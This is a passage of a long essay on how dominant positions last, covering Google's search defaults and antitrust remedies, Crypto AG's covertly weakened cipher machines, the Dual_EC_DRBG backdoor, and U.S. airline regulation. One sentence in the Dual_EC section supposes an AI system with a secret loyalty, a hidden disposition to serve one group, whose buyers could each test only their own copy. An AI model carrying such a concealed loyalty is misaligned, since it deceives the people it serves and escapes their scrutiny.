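Many of them, though, were almost indifferent between Google and Bing, while a smaller number strongly preferred Google. An offer of $1 for two weeks gave Bing 31% of the searches in that group, and $25 raised its share only to 74%.

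Allcott and colleagues also secretly made Bing worse for some of the people they were paying, by reversing the order of the links on each page. These participants noticed that the results were less relevant, but Bing's share in the group fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The economists could not distinguish this effect from zero, though it might have been as large as nine points. Before trying Bing, Google users had expected its links to be almost as bad as the reversed ones were. The economists also cite the 2024 ruling's account of Google's internal experiments, which suggested that Google could make its search engine significantly worse without losing much revenue.

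Rivals had therefore nearly matched Google technically for some users and some searches, but not all. Google's case does not cleanly show what a position is worth after a lead has ended, because Google still had part of its lead.

The default itself would keep its value, however, even for a company with a weaker product. In the simulations, making Bing the default on Chrome would cut Google's share there from 99% to 54%, even though many of the people who ended up on Bing would strongly prefer Google. Their loss would average $73 per person a year across the desktop market.

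Who would collect that value is less certain. Google owns Chrome and Android, but it pays Apple for default placement on the iPhone. If a rival's search engine were as good and earned as much per search, the rival could bid as much as Google, and the price would rise until most of the profit went to Apple. Google's better search and larger advertising business have kept the payments affordable. Apple has the more durable position because it makes the phone.

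### What the court ordered, and the appeals

Mehta ruled on remedies in September 2025 in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The Justice Department had asked for the sale of Chrome and a ban on payments for default placement. Mehta refused both requests. He also rejected a possible later sale of Android and a requirement to show users a choice screen. His order bars Google from signing exclusive contracts for its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or its AI assistant, Gemini. Google must also give qualified competitors some of its search index and data on how people use its results, and sell them search results while they build their own engines. The order lasts six years. In December 2025 Mehta limited default contracts to one year.

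Generative AI was a major reason for this restraint. No witness at the 2023 liability trial described AI products as a near-term threat to search engines, but by the remedies hearing they were a central subject. Mehta thought that AI companies, with their enormous funding, were better placed to compete with Google than any conventional search company had been for years, and that they might even outbid it for default placement. A ban on payments would have immediately hurt browser developers and phone makers, some of them badly. Mehta also extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Gemini so that Google could not use such contracts to win the market for generative AI.

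Mehta ordered Google to share click records, which the experiment suggests is one of the remedies that would change Google's share least. He refused to ban payments for default placement, the remedy that the experiment suggests would change it most. But the experiment also suggests a reason to refuse the ban, because Bing would probably buy the defaults if Google could not, leaving millions of people with a search engine they liked less. Mehta's order also covers parts of the search index, which the economists did not study and which may be more useful to a newcomer than click records.

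Both sides appealed. The federal enforcers want the appeals court to reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue that Google otherwise remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the whole verdict overturned, and argues in its brief that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, so in early December the verdict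 and the remedies could both still be reversed.

### What AI assistants have done to Google's share

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT can answer many of the questions that people used to type into a search engine, and people can use them without changing their default search engine. They are therefore a test of whether Google's position can survive a change of technology that its contracts were not written for.

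Google's share of search has hardly moved by the usual measure, which compares Google only with other search engines. Stan (2026), in *Google dominance is cracking in the AI era*, still put it at 90% in June 2026. In November Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said that ChatGPT now handled about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s*, points out that Fry gave no Google figure, period or region for the comparison. Outside estimates are lower. The search-data company Ahrefs put the ratio at 12% in February, and another firm, seoClarity, put it at 7.5%. The ratio rises to nearly a fifth if every ChatGPT message is counted, including requests to write essays and computer code.

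If Google has a 90% share of searches, other search engines handle about 11 for every 100 on Google. Adding 20 for ChatGPT would reduce Google's share to 76%, and adding 7.5 would reduce it to 84%. Either would be a larger loss than Bing caused in the decade before 2020, during which Google's share rose.

So far, most ChatGPT use seems to add to Google use rather than replace it. *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* (Southern, 2026) reports that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google, according to the web-traffic firm Similarweb, although other research finds that people are searching less and clicking on fewer results. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years.

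Google has also put AI answers where people already search. In May 2026 it introduced a search box that takes long questions, pictures and video, as part of what EMARKETER's *Google seeks to reinvent search as AI competition intensifies with OpenAI* (2026) calls Google's biggest search redesign in 25 years. An EMARKETER analyst thinks Google will win if it can convince people that they don't need to go anywhere else for AI answers. This resembles Allcott and colleagues' finding that defaults work by keeping people from trying the alternative, although in this case more than a billion people have already tried it.

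Gemini has also caught up quickly. It had reached 1 billion users by October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had less than half of the AI assistant market by June and that Gemini was gaining. OpenAI's early lead in assistants did not give it a hold on the market like Google's in search, at least in the first three and a half years.

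Google's search revenue is under more pressure than its market share. Search revenue grew 12% year over year to $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, down from growth of 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second. Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, said that AI Mode, its conversational version of search, earned less than ordinary search. Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, also finds that AI Mode's usage is growing faster than its revenue. OpenAI is not yet taking much of this money. Fry put its advertising revenue at an annual rate of just over $1 billion, less than half a percent of Google's search revenue.

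Google pays for defaults out of what it earns on each search. If AI answers keep earning less, the default on a phone will be worth less to Google, and a well-funded AI company will find it easier to outbid Google for it. The one-year limit on contracts, if it survives the appeals, lets such a company bid every year.

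## Crypto AG and the weakened encryption standard

In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly became equal owners of Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. The CIA owned all of it from 1993 to 2018. Many of the machines had weaknesses that let American and German codebreakers read the customers' messages. The customers couldn't refuse this arrangement because they didn't know about it. The CIA and the BND therefore needed only the agreement of Crypto's founder, whereas Google needed the agreement of every phone maker it paid for default placement.

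The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, was later responsible for Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that became part of an American standard in 2006. Outside experts pointed out its weakness the following year, and by 2014 it was being withdrawn.

### A lead that better machines would have ended

After the Second World War, American and British codebreakers could read the secret messages of most countries, including allies. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a history by two Dutch specialists who advised the journalists investigating the case, describes how easily this lead could be lost. In 1948 the Soviet Union changed all its cipher systems and supplied the new ones to North Korea, whose messages the Americans could not read during the Korean War. Most other countries used machines designed by Boris Hagelin, a Swedish engineer who had made a fortune from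 a wartime model for the US Army, and he was working on better ones.

William Friedman, a leading American codebreaker and a friend of Hagelin's, visited the factory in 1946. He warned that if the machines kept improving, the Americans would sooner or later face "greatly increased difficulties" in reading foreign messages. Hagelin's next model, the CX-52, defeated all existing methods of attack.

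In 1950 Friedman proposed paying Hagelin $700,000 to sell other countries only machines that the Americans could break. Friedman's superiors didn't trust Hagelin and turned the plan down, then rejected a revised version in 1951. Hagelin acted as if they had accepted. He kept the Americans informed about his customers and in 1952 sent Friedman a nearly finished CX-52 to examine. *Operation Rubicon* (Dobson, 2020) describes the informal understanding that followed, under which Hagelin would sell inferior machines to certain countries and the United States would have first refusal on the company when he retired.

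Hagelin's unwritten promise gave the Americans a weak position. In 1957, with unsold machines piling up, he secretly sold 347 of the stronger ones to countries on the American list of forbidden customers. In 1960, the CIA replaced the promise with a written licence, paying him $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant.

The licence only let the Americans keep strong machines out of certain hands. They gained much more when cipher machines began to move from mechanical wheels to electronic circuits in the mid-1960s. Hagelin had done most of the company's design work himself, and his engineers knew little about electronics. The NSA offered to design the part that encrypted messages. One of its mathematicians, Peter Jenks, had worked out how to build a circuit whose output looked random to outsiders but which the NSA could break. The agency could now put a weak machine in any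 country that bought from Crypto, and Crypto depended on the agency for a product it could not yet make alone.

### The purchase of 1970

Hagelin was by then in his seventies, and in 1967 French and German intelligence offered to buy him out. The Americans hesitated for two years. The NSA favored bringing in Siemens, the German electronics company, but opposed any French involvement. The CIA and the BND bought the company without France on 4 June 1970 for 25 million Swiss francs (about $7 million), splitting the cost equally.

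Twenty years passed between Friedman's first proposal and the purchase of Crypto AG. A less cooperative founder could have ended the Americans' lead long before then by selling the CX-52 to anyone who wanted it.

The buyers hid their ownership by using bearer shares, which belong to whoever physically holds them. The apparent owner, a Liechtenstein law firm, did not know that the BND was behind the deal, and the German trust company that handled the purchase did not know about the CIA's role. Siemens had backed out of buying a stake, but it agreed to pose as the owner if anyone asked awkward questions. It also provided a board of technical advisers, through which the BND could influence Crypto's designs. NSA experts who visited Crypto pretended to work for a consulting firm that did not exist.

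Crypto sold two grades of machine, strong and weak. The weak machines' encryption took much less work to break than the customer believed, provided that the codebreaker knew the method and had powerful computers. With one known exception, these machines did not transmit the key or contain a secret switch. Switzerland, Sweden and, at first, all of NATO could buy the strong machines. But the NSA kept moving allies to the weak list, including Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey, over the BND's objections.

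### What the owners could read

*The Washington Post* reported in 2020 that Crypto had sold equipment to more than 120 countries since the 1950s. *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, gives the number as over 60, close to the number of customers named in the leaked intelligence documents.

At its height, according to Crypto Museum, the company was the preferred supplier for 80 to 90% of the world market. In 1977 the NSA could read about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted. It estimated that without Crypto the figure would have been 29% or less, so the company accounted for about half of what the agency could read. The *Post* reports that in parts of the 1980s, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages the NSA decoded came from Crypto's machines. These numbers come mainly from the agencies' own histories, written by people who had reason to present the operation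 as a success, but a comparison with other machines also suggests that Crypto made a large difference. Around 1980 the NSA could read 96% of the messages from Crypto's electronic machines and about 7% of those from new machines made by Gretag, a Swiss competitor that had refused to cooperate.

The operation also paid for itself for years. Crypto's sales more than tripled between 1970 and 1975, and the BND used its share of the profits to fund other work. According to a CIA report quoted by The Daily Beast, the customers were "paying good money" to have at least two other countries read their secrets. As with Google's search advertising, revenue from customers sustained the position.

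Some of the messages the owners read were about terrible crimes. The National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices* (2020) says South American military governments used the machines during Argentina's "dirty war" against dissidents, which raises the question of how much American officials knew about the killings.

### Repairs that kept the machines breakable

Almost nobody who worked at Crypto knew who owned it. This protected the secret, but honest engineers kept finding the weaknesses and fixing them. In the 1970s the head of research, Peter Frutiger, gave the Syrian army a secure replacement for a weak voice encryptor. Syria was an important target, and the NSA lost access to its messages. Crypto's chief executive fired Frutiger in 1977, against the wishes of the NSA, which thought a resentful former employee would be more dangerous. Frutiger said in 2020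 that he had known about the operation all along and had left for reasons of conscience. The company then hired Mengia Caflisch, who soon broke the NSA's latest algorithm and designed a machine that the agency could not read. By the time the NSA had a weaker chip ready, it was too late to stop production of the first 50 machines.

Customers found weaknesses too. Italy and Egypt complained in 1976, and the Argentine navy discovered in 1979 that someone who knew a short stretch of a message could break the rest. Each time, Crypto supplied a better algorithm from the NSA that the agency could still break, though doing so took more computing power. Owning the company gave the agencies a lasting opportunity to weaken the machines and reduced the technical lead they needed, but they could use that opportunity only while their mathematicians and computers were ahead of the customers'.

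From about 1980, Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician who knew about the operation, had to satisfy both sides. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina learned that the British and Americans had read its messages, and it demanded an explanation. Widman blamed an old voice scrambler and falsely assured the Argentines that nobody had broken their main cipher machines, and they kept buying from Crypto.

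### Suspected for decades

In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of Crypto's top salesmen, and accused him of spying. The BND paid $1 million for his release after the White House refused to contribute. Back in Switzerland, he lost his job and told the press that German and American intelligence were behind the company. The BND was already worried about exposure, the cost of the operation and the spying on its European partners. In December 1993 it agreed to leave the operation, and the CIA eventually paid $17.1 million for the BND's shares.

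Swiss authorities had several chances to learn the truth about Crypto. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services, describes a tip from Crypto's former head of research in 1977. The army's signals office did not obtain a suitable machine until 1982. A year later it concluded that it could neither prove nor disprove the accusation, although the circuits did not match the user's manual. After Bühler went public, police questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two could describe any alleged tampering from their own knowledge. The police ended their investigation in May 1995 without finding out who owned Crypto.

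The Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993 that American and German intelligence owned Crypto AG, but when the police asked, it replied that it had no evidence of foreign services behind the company. Only the head of the service and one or two others knew at any one time. They wanted to break the weak machines' encryption themselves, and later did so with American consent. Swiss ministers did not find out until 2019.

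The operation continued after the Swiss intelligence service discovered it, because the service gained more from sharing the secret than from revealing it. Anyone who finds a weakness in encryption has the same choice. Unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but the companies say they told the US government before announcing the findings in December 2026.

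The GPDel concluded that the cooperation was legal but made Switzerland partly responsible for Crypto's activities. It also found that the intelligence chiefs should not have decided on it alone. A member of the delegation still called the eavesdropping a service to the country, according to Swissinfo. The BND had not wanted to tell German politicians about the purchase either, and informed the chancellor's intelligence coordinator only after Siemens had dropped out and the BND needed money. In both countries, most elected leaders did not know about the position that a few officials held.

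Technology reduced the value of the position well before the exposure. Academics began publishing research on encryption in the 1970s, and by the late 1980s the NSA found it hard to hide weaknesses in its algorithms from informed customers. Saddam Hussein insisted that Iraq make its own equipment. Encryption later moved into cheap software, and messages travelled by routes that were harder to intercept. In 2018 the CIA sold off the company's assets.

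Two years later, *The Washington Post*, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF revealed the story, drawing on internal CIA and BND histories. The CIA had already left, so the damage fell mainly on the entrepreneur who had bought Crypto's international business. The Swiss government suspended the company's export licence, and within five months the company announced plans to lay off 83 of its 85 employees.

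### A weakness in two published numbers

Computers encrypt messages with keys made from random numbers. Anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys and read the messages, however good the rest of the encryption is. An intelligence agency with influence over a popular random-number generator could therefore gain access to many companies' products without owning any of the companies.

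The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the encryption standards that American government agencies use, and companies that want to sell to the government follow them too. The law requires NIST to consult the NSA, which has more expertise. In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four approved random-number generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which came from the NSA. Dual_EC_DRBG was much slower than the others and depended on two constants that the NSA had supplied without convincingly explaining how it chose them.

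In a simplified version with ordinary numbers, suppose that the two published constants are 5 and 10 and that the generator's first hidden number is 7. The generator raises 5 to the power of 7, divides the result by 23 and outputs the remainder, 17, as its random number. It then does the same with 10 to get its next hidden number, 14. Whoever chose the constants secretly knows that they are related, because 5 cubed is 125, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 23. That person can therefore cube any output, divide by 23 and take the remainder to get the next hidden number.

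| Hidden number | Output that everyone can see | Remainder when the output is cubed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 17 | 14 |
| 14 | 13 | 12 |
| 12 | 18 | 13 |

Someone who knows the secret and sees the first output, 17, can calculate that the next hidden number is 14 and the next output is 13, and can then calculate every output after that. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret by trial and error. Dual_EC_DRBG instead uses points on a mathematical curve and a secret of almost 80 digits, which nobody has published a practical way to find. It also leaves out a small part of each output, so someone with the secret has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

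Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the problem in a short talk at a cryptography conference in August 2007, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*. They did not accuse anyone of deliberately creating a back door. Whoever chose the constants could have known the secret needed to predict the generator's output, or could have chosen them at random and been unable to predict it, and nobody else could tell which. A designer can avoid such doubts by deriving constants with a published method that leaves no room for choice.

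NIST kept the generator in its standard for six more years. In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, indicated that the NSA had written the standard and deliberately put the weakness in it. That month NIST advised against using the generator, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from its draft guidance. The NSA has never admitted having the secret, although its research director wrote in 2015 that the agency should have stopped supporting the generator once researchers found the potential for a trapdoor.

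Dual_EC_DRBG was so slow that few companies would have chosen it on its merits. Reuters reported in December 2013 that RSA, a leading security company, had received $10 million from the NSA in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its software products. According to Reuters, RSA adopted it before NIST approved it, and the NSA cited this early adoption as an argument for approval. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. The sum is tiny beside what Google pays Apple to be the default search engine, but it would have bought the same advantage, because RSA's customers also tended to keep the default. They had a public warning from 2007, but RSA did not tell them to switch until 2013.

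### Why one secret lasted so much longer

The number of people who knew a secret does not explain these cases well. Perhaps only a handful at the NSA ever knew the number behind Dual_EC_DRBG. Several chief executives knew Crypto's secret, as did the two intelligence services, later one, that owned the company. The Americans had also briefed the British, company insiders probably kept the Swedes informed, and the French had guessed. Crypto's secret was protected because nearly all of these people were either reading the messages or working for someone who was.

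It mattered more who could examine the product and share their findings. NIST had to publish Dual_EC_DRBG so that companies could use it, and a single talk could warn all of them. Crypto's customers were governments that examined their machines in secret, complained in private and had little wish to warn one another. When the Argentine navy found a weakness in its machines in 1979, it accepted the repair, but it mainly wanted to break its neighbours' machines and to have Crypto promise not to tell them about the flaw. Buyers of an AI system with a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group, would be similarly isolated if each could test only its own copy.

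Crypto's customers also had few good alternatives. In the early 1980s Chile threatened to buy from Datotek, an American company, and Widman replied that Datotek would not get an export licence. He could be confident because the NSA had a say in the licences. Egypt did leave for an Austrian supplier, which Western intelligence also controlled. Gretag's machines were secure, but Crypto cut its prices to compete and the agencies ran smear campaigns against Gretag. A software developer who distrusted Dual_EC_DRBG, by contrast, could use any of the other three generators in the same standard, all of which were faster.

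Suspicion without proof did little harm to Crypto, because a government that acted on a rumour would have had to replace its whole communications system, perhaps with something worse. Iran had heard the rumours for years, and in 1988 the Americans still decrypted 19,000 of its messages, 80 to 90% of the total. In 1995 *The Baltimore Sun* described the NSA's involvement, citing the minutes of a meeting and naming an NSA employee who had attended it, and Crypto's chief executive dismissed the article as an invention. Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, thought that only the documents were new in the revelations of 2020.

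There was no proof against Dual_EC_DRBG for six years either. Cryptographers could avoid it on suspicion alone because doing so took almost no effort, and it stayed in use mainly where someone else had chosen it for the user.

### Other people's use of the weakness

The owners of a hidden weakness cannot be sure that only they can exploit it. According to Crypto Museum, the NSA declined to help Britain break Argentina's messages during the Falklands War, and the Dutch navy showed the British how to do it instead. The Netherlands belonged to a secret alliance of five European countries, which kept reading messages encrypted on Crypto's weaker machines after the BND sold its shares.

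In these cases the other countries needed skilled codebreakers, but an intruder could take over the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG just by replacing a constant. The American company Juniper Networks had used the generator since 2008 in firewalls that protect office networks and the encrypted connections between them. Juniper had chosen its own constant instead of NIST's and had added a second generator to scramble the output, but a programming error made the software skip that step.

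In 2012 intruders replaced a constant in Juniper's source code with one of their own. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway et al., 2016) examined the software and found that this change alone would let whoever had chosen the new constant decrypt customers' traffic from a recording alone. Juniper did not notice until late 2015. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that people involved in the company's investigation had linked the change to a hacking group working for the Chinese government. Nobody has established whether the NSA could ever read traffic protected by Juniper's original constant, but US government departments were among the customers that the new one exposed.

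## American airlines under a regulator that admitted no rivals

In 1938 Congress gave the airlines then flying in the United States an almost automatic right to a licence, and made newcomers prove that the public needed their service. The regulator, soon named the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), admitted no new major airline for almost four decades. The airlines held their position openly, by law, until Congress voted in 1978 to end it. The CIA and the BND, by contrast, had to hide their control of Crypto AG to keep it.

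### Licences for the airlines already flying

The airlines had no technology that a rival could not buy. *Financial Implications of Regulatory Change in the Airline Industry* (Levine, 1976) describes entry into the business as relatively easy, and new firms kept trying. The existing airlines had a head start of about a dozen years but had mostly lost money in that time. *Competition Among Domestic Trunk Airlines* cites testimony by the president of their trade association that half of the $125 million invested in airlines was gone. The association blamed excessive competition, and many members of Congress were ready to believe it in the middle of the Depression.

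According to an article published by Caltech, the airlines lobbied for a couple of years for what became the U.S. *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938), and a lawyer for their association drafted it. The Act barred airlines from flying between states without a certificate for each route. An airline could keep any route it had flown continuously since 14 May 1938, less than six weeks before the Act passed. It had to apply within 120 days and prove only that it had been operating, and the regulator had to grant the certificate unless the service had been "inadequate and inefficient". Giving existing firms automatic rights that newcomers must apply for under a new rule is called grandfathering.

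A newcomer had to show that it was "fit, willing, and able" to provide the service and that "the public convenience and necessity" required it. Any interested person, including an airline already flying the route, could file a protest against the application.

Between 1939 and 1941 the regulators considered 23 grandfather applications from domestic airlines and refused only three. Sixteen of the successful applicants flew the country's main routes and became known as the trunk airlines. Some were tiny. Even in 1948, Colonial had less than a twentieth of American Airlines' capacity. To qualify, an airline needed only to have been flying for a few months at the required time, and the right it gained lasted 40 years.

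### Seventy-nine applications

Levine reports that between 1950 and 1974 the CAB received 79 applications from would-be entrants to scheduled domestic service and granted none of them, a figure he takes from a 1975 Senate report. The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation* also gives the number as 79, but describes it as the number of airlines that had applied to become trunk carriers since 1950. Either way, the count leaves out the 1940s and everyone who thought applying was pointless. The number of new trunk airlines that the CAB certified between 1938 and 1976 is less ambiguous. It was zero, according to Bailey, in *Air Transportation Deregulation*. (Elizabeth Bailey, an economist, joined the board in 1977.)

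Mergers meanwhile reduced the 16 trunk airlines to ten, although the market had grown to more than 240 times its 1938 size.

The CAB did license 86 new airlines of other kinds. Some of these served small towns and fed passengers to the trunk airlines, but they still had less than 10% of domestic traffic in 1978. The board also protected the trunk airlines from one another. A trunk airline that wanted to fly a competitor's route had to show that it would not harm the competitor (Borenstein and Rose, 2014, *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*). In 1958, a single airline had at least 90% of the traffic on 23 of the 100 busiest routes, and two airlines together had at least 90% on another 57. By the early 1970s the board was refusing to hear any application for a new route, and the refusal lasted almost six years, according to Kahn's *Is it Time to Re‐regulate the Airline Industry?*.

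### Fares inside California

The CAB had no authority over an airline that never crossed a state line. It tried several legal arguments for regulating such airlines anyway, and succeeded in Hawaii. But Pacific Southwest Airlines (PSA) remained outside its control in California, as did Southwest in Texas from 1971. California's own regulator could not control entry until 1965 and did little to control fares.

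Economists could therefore compare fares on similar routes with and without CAB regulation. The first pair of fares below comes from a 1965 article by Levine, and the second from Senate hearings in 1975.

| Year | Los Angeles–San Francisco on PSA (338 miles) | Boston–Washington on CAB-regulated airlines (399 miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | $11.43 | $24.65 |
| 1974 | $18.75 | $41.67 |

In 1974 the regulated fare was about 10.4 cents a mile and PSA's was 5.5 cents.

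The airlines argued that the comparison was unfair, so the Senate's investigators checked the likely reasons. About 915,000 people a year flew the Californian route and 981,000 the eastern one, so PSA did not have a busier market. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates safety, found no extra cost from eastern weather. The airlines' trade association could account for only about $6 of a difference of $20 to $30 on most routes.

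Much of the difference came from how many passengers each plane carried. American put 121 seats in a Boeing 727-200 and filled 55% of them on average, while PSA put 158 seats in the same plane and filled 60%. PSA therefore carried about 95 people per flight to American's 67. If the two flights cost the same, PSA's cost per passenger would have been 30% lower. Its fare per mile was 47% lower, so PSA must also have saved money in other ways. Borenstein and Rose mention that its pilots and aircraft spent more of their time flying.

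Other studies reached similar results, so the evidence doesn't rest on one busy route in good weather. In 1972 the economist Theodore Keeler estimated what flights would cost under competition. His model predicted California's intrastate fares to within about 3%, and he estimated that regulated fares elsewhere were 20% to nearly 100% above cost, with the largest margins generally on long routes. Congress's auditors at the GAO found his method generally valid in *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible in the United States*. Jordan (1975) also estimated, in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, that regulation raised fares by as much as 50 to 100%. Southwest gave economists a similar comparison in Texas, where it charged low fares and was soon profitable.

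### The theory of regulatory capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He wrote mostly about other industries, such as oil and trucking, but noted in passing that the CAB had not allowed a single new trunk airline. His idea became known as regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his article never used the phrase.

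Stigler's theory explains why an industry would rather have control over entry than a cash subsidy. A subsidy attracts new firms that want a share of it, whereas a licensing requirement keeps them out. Bell had gained similar protection from state commissions.

It also explains how a few companies can get their way in a democracy. Suppose a rule costs 10 million travellers $5 a year each and brings ten airlines $4 million each. The travellers lose $50 million and the airlines gain $40 million, so the country is worse off. But hardly anyone would write to Congress to save $5, while an airline could spend $1 million on lobbying and still come out $3 million ahead. The airlines are also few enough to agree on who pays for what. ProMarket (2021) traces this last point to the economist Mancur Olson.

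In the economist Sam Peltzman's 1976 version of the theory, regulators want political support and can get it from customers as well as producers, so they seldom give an industry everything it wants. They may favour airlines in one decade and passengers in the next. His version fits the CAB's treatment of small towns, which got flights that their own fares did not pay for.

#### Did Congress mean to protect the airlines?

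Levine wrote in 1976 that Congress had passed the 1938 Act "largely at the behest of the industry". He changed his mind after working at the CAB during its reforms. *Revisionism Revised?* (Levine, 1981) argues that Congress was trying to serve the public and made a mistake. Airlines were new, competition seemed to be ruining firms everywhere, and nobody yet knew how badly this kind of regulation would work. Members of Congress also wanted reliable air mail and an industry that could help in a war.

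The record of the debate supports both readings. Senator Pat McCarran, who managed the bill in the Senate, denied that it would freeze the existing airlines in place or give anyone a monopoly, but he said in the same speech that the pioneers should get the best of "the break". Levine concedes that his account is not obviously correct, and it is flattering to a reformer. But both explanations could be true, since the airlines may have written a law for their own benefit and persuaded Congress that it would benefit everyone.

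*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that people allege capture too easily. It asks the accuser to say what the public interest required, to show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and to show that the industry intended and helped to cause the change. For the airlines, California's fares roughly show what the public was missing, and the lobbying before 1938 shows intent. It is harder to prove that the airlines caused the board to refuse new airlines over the next 40 years, because its members may have sincerely believed that newcomers would wreck the industry. The same test would suit the charge of capture that critics bring against proposals to license frontier AI developers.

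#### Where the money went

Kahn says the trunk airlines earned an average return of only 3% on shareholders' equity in the first half of the 1970s. If the airlines had captured their regulator, they should have been much more profitable.

The CAB controlled fares, but the 1938 Act did not let it limit how many flights an airline scheduled. Airlines could not compete on price, so they competed on convenience by adding flights. Suppose that 300 people a day fly a route at $40 each, and that each flight costs $2,400. Five flights with 60 passengers each would cover their costs. If the CAB raises the fare to $48 and nobody stops flying, the airlines make a profit of $2,400 a day, which is enough to pay for a sixth flight. One airline adds that flight to win passengers from the others. The profit is then gone, each plane carries 50 passengers instead of 60, and every passenger pays $8 more.

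The weaker airlines would then ask the CAB for another increase, and usually get it. By the early 1970s the average plane was less than half full. The airlines had also removed seats to give passengers more room. Levine calculated that with a normal number of seats, planes that were officially 53% full in 1975 would have been 39% full.

This weakens the claim that regulation made the airlines rich, but regulation still gave them financial security. When an airline got into trouble, the board gave it a profitable route or arranged for a healthier airline to take it over, so investors and lenders rarely lost much. The law also made it hard for other aviation companies to buy an airline against its managers' wishes. Pilots probably gained too, although most estimates put the effect on airline wages at only 10 to 15%. Managers, lenders and employees may have done better than shareholders.

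### How the airlines lost

Fares rose quickly in the early 1970s, as inflation and an oil shock pushed up costs. The CAB also ended discounts for young people, which angered many students and their parents. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the board. Stephen Breyer, a Harvard law professor who later joined the Supreme Court, organised them. The hearings examined whether fares were too high, whether the CAB had blocked entry, and whether reform would hurt small towns. The comparison with PSA made it easy for voters to see that fares were too high.

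That October President Ford proposed a bill to let competition set fares. According to The White House's *Airline Regulatory Reform* (1975), the bill would stop an outdated system from protecting inefficiency. Hardly any airlines supported it. The unions opposed reform too, and so did airport operators, whose borrowing relied on long leases with the protected airlines.

The regulator then began to favor competition. John Robson, President Ford's choice as chairman, began to approve discounts in 1976. Alfred Kahn, an economist who had written the leading book on regulation, succeeded him under President Carter in 1977 and went much further. The 1938 Act had made newcomers prove that the public needed them. Kahn's board began asking the airlines to show why it should *not* allow deep discounts on up to 35% of tickets, or let any airline fly to neglected airports such as Newark and Baltimore.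 The airlines' protection had depended heavily on how the board interpreted a vague phrase, and a president could appoint people who interpreted it differently.

Congress deregulated air cargo first, in November 1977. The cargo airlines wanted this, and the passenger airlines were too busy with their own bill to object. Federal Express could now fly large planes, and its share price rose from $9.16 to $34.75 in two months. This success made the passenger bill easier to pass. In October 1978 the final version passed the Senate 82 to 4 and the House 356 to 6. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-504* (1978) required the CAB to treat encouraging new airlines as part of the public interest. It phased out control over routes by the end of 1981 and over fares about a year later, and the CAB closed in 1985.

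Stigler's theory does not explain this well, because a small, organised and well-funded industry lost to millions of passengers who each had little reason to fight. Levine thinks Congress simply corrected its mistake once the evidence was clear, and that the examples of California and Texas were probably indispensable. Bailey gives more credit to politicians such as Kennedy, who found they could win support by taking up the passengers' cause. Peltzman has suggested that the industry's stake in regulation had changed, which is plausible because flying empty seats had used up so much of the profit. The airlines were also no longer united in their opposition by the time of the vote, and Congress won over small towns by promising them subsidised flights, which it still funds.

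Borenstein and Rose find none of these explanations fully satisfying. Congress and the regulators were also deregulating trucking, natural gas and banking around then, so the cause was probably not specific to airlines. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) concludes from the research since 1971 that Stigler's pessimism about regulation is right in some cases but not all. The CAB fits his view well until about 1975 but poorly after that.

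Passengers benefited, though less than the simplest figures suggest. Adjusted for inflation, average fares per mile fell by 2.0% a year in the decade after 1978, but they had fallen by 2.1% a year in the decade before, largely because planes had improved. A better comparison is with the fares given by the CAB's fare-setting formula, which the government still updates. In 2011 actual fares were about 26% lower than those, which Borenstein and Rose estimate saved passengers roughly $31 billion that year. Some of this saving came from fuller planes, which are less comfortable.

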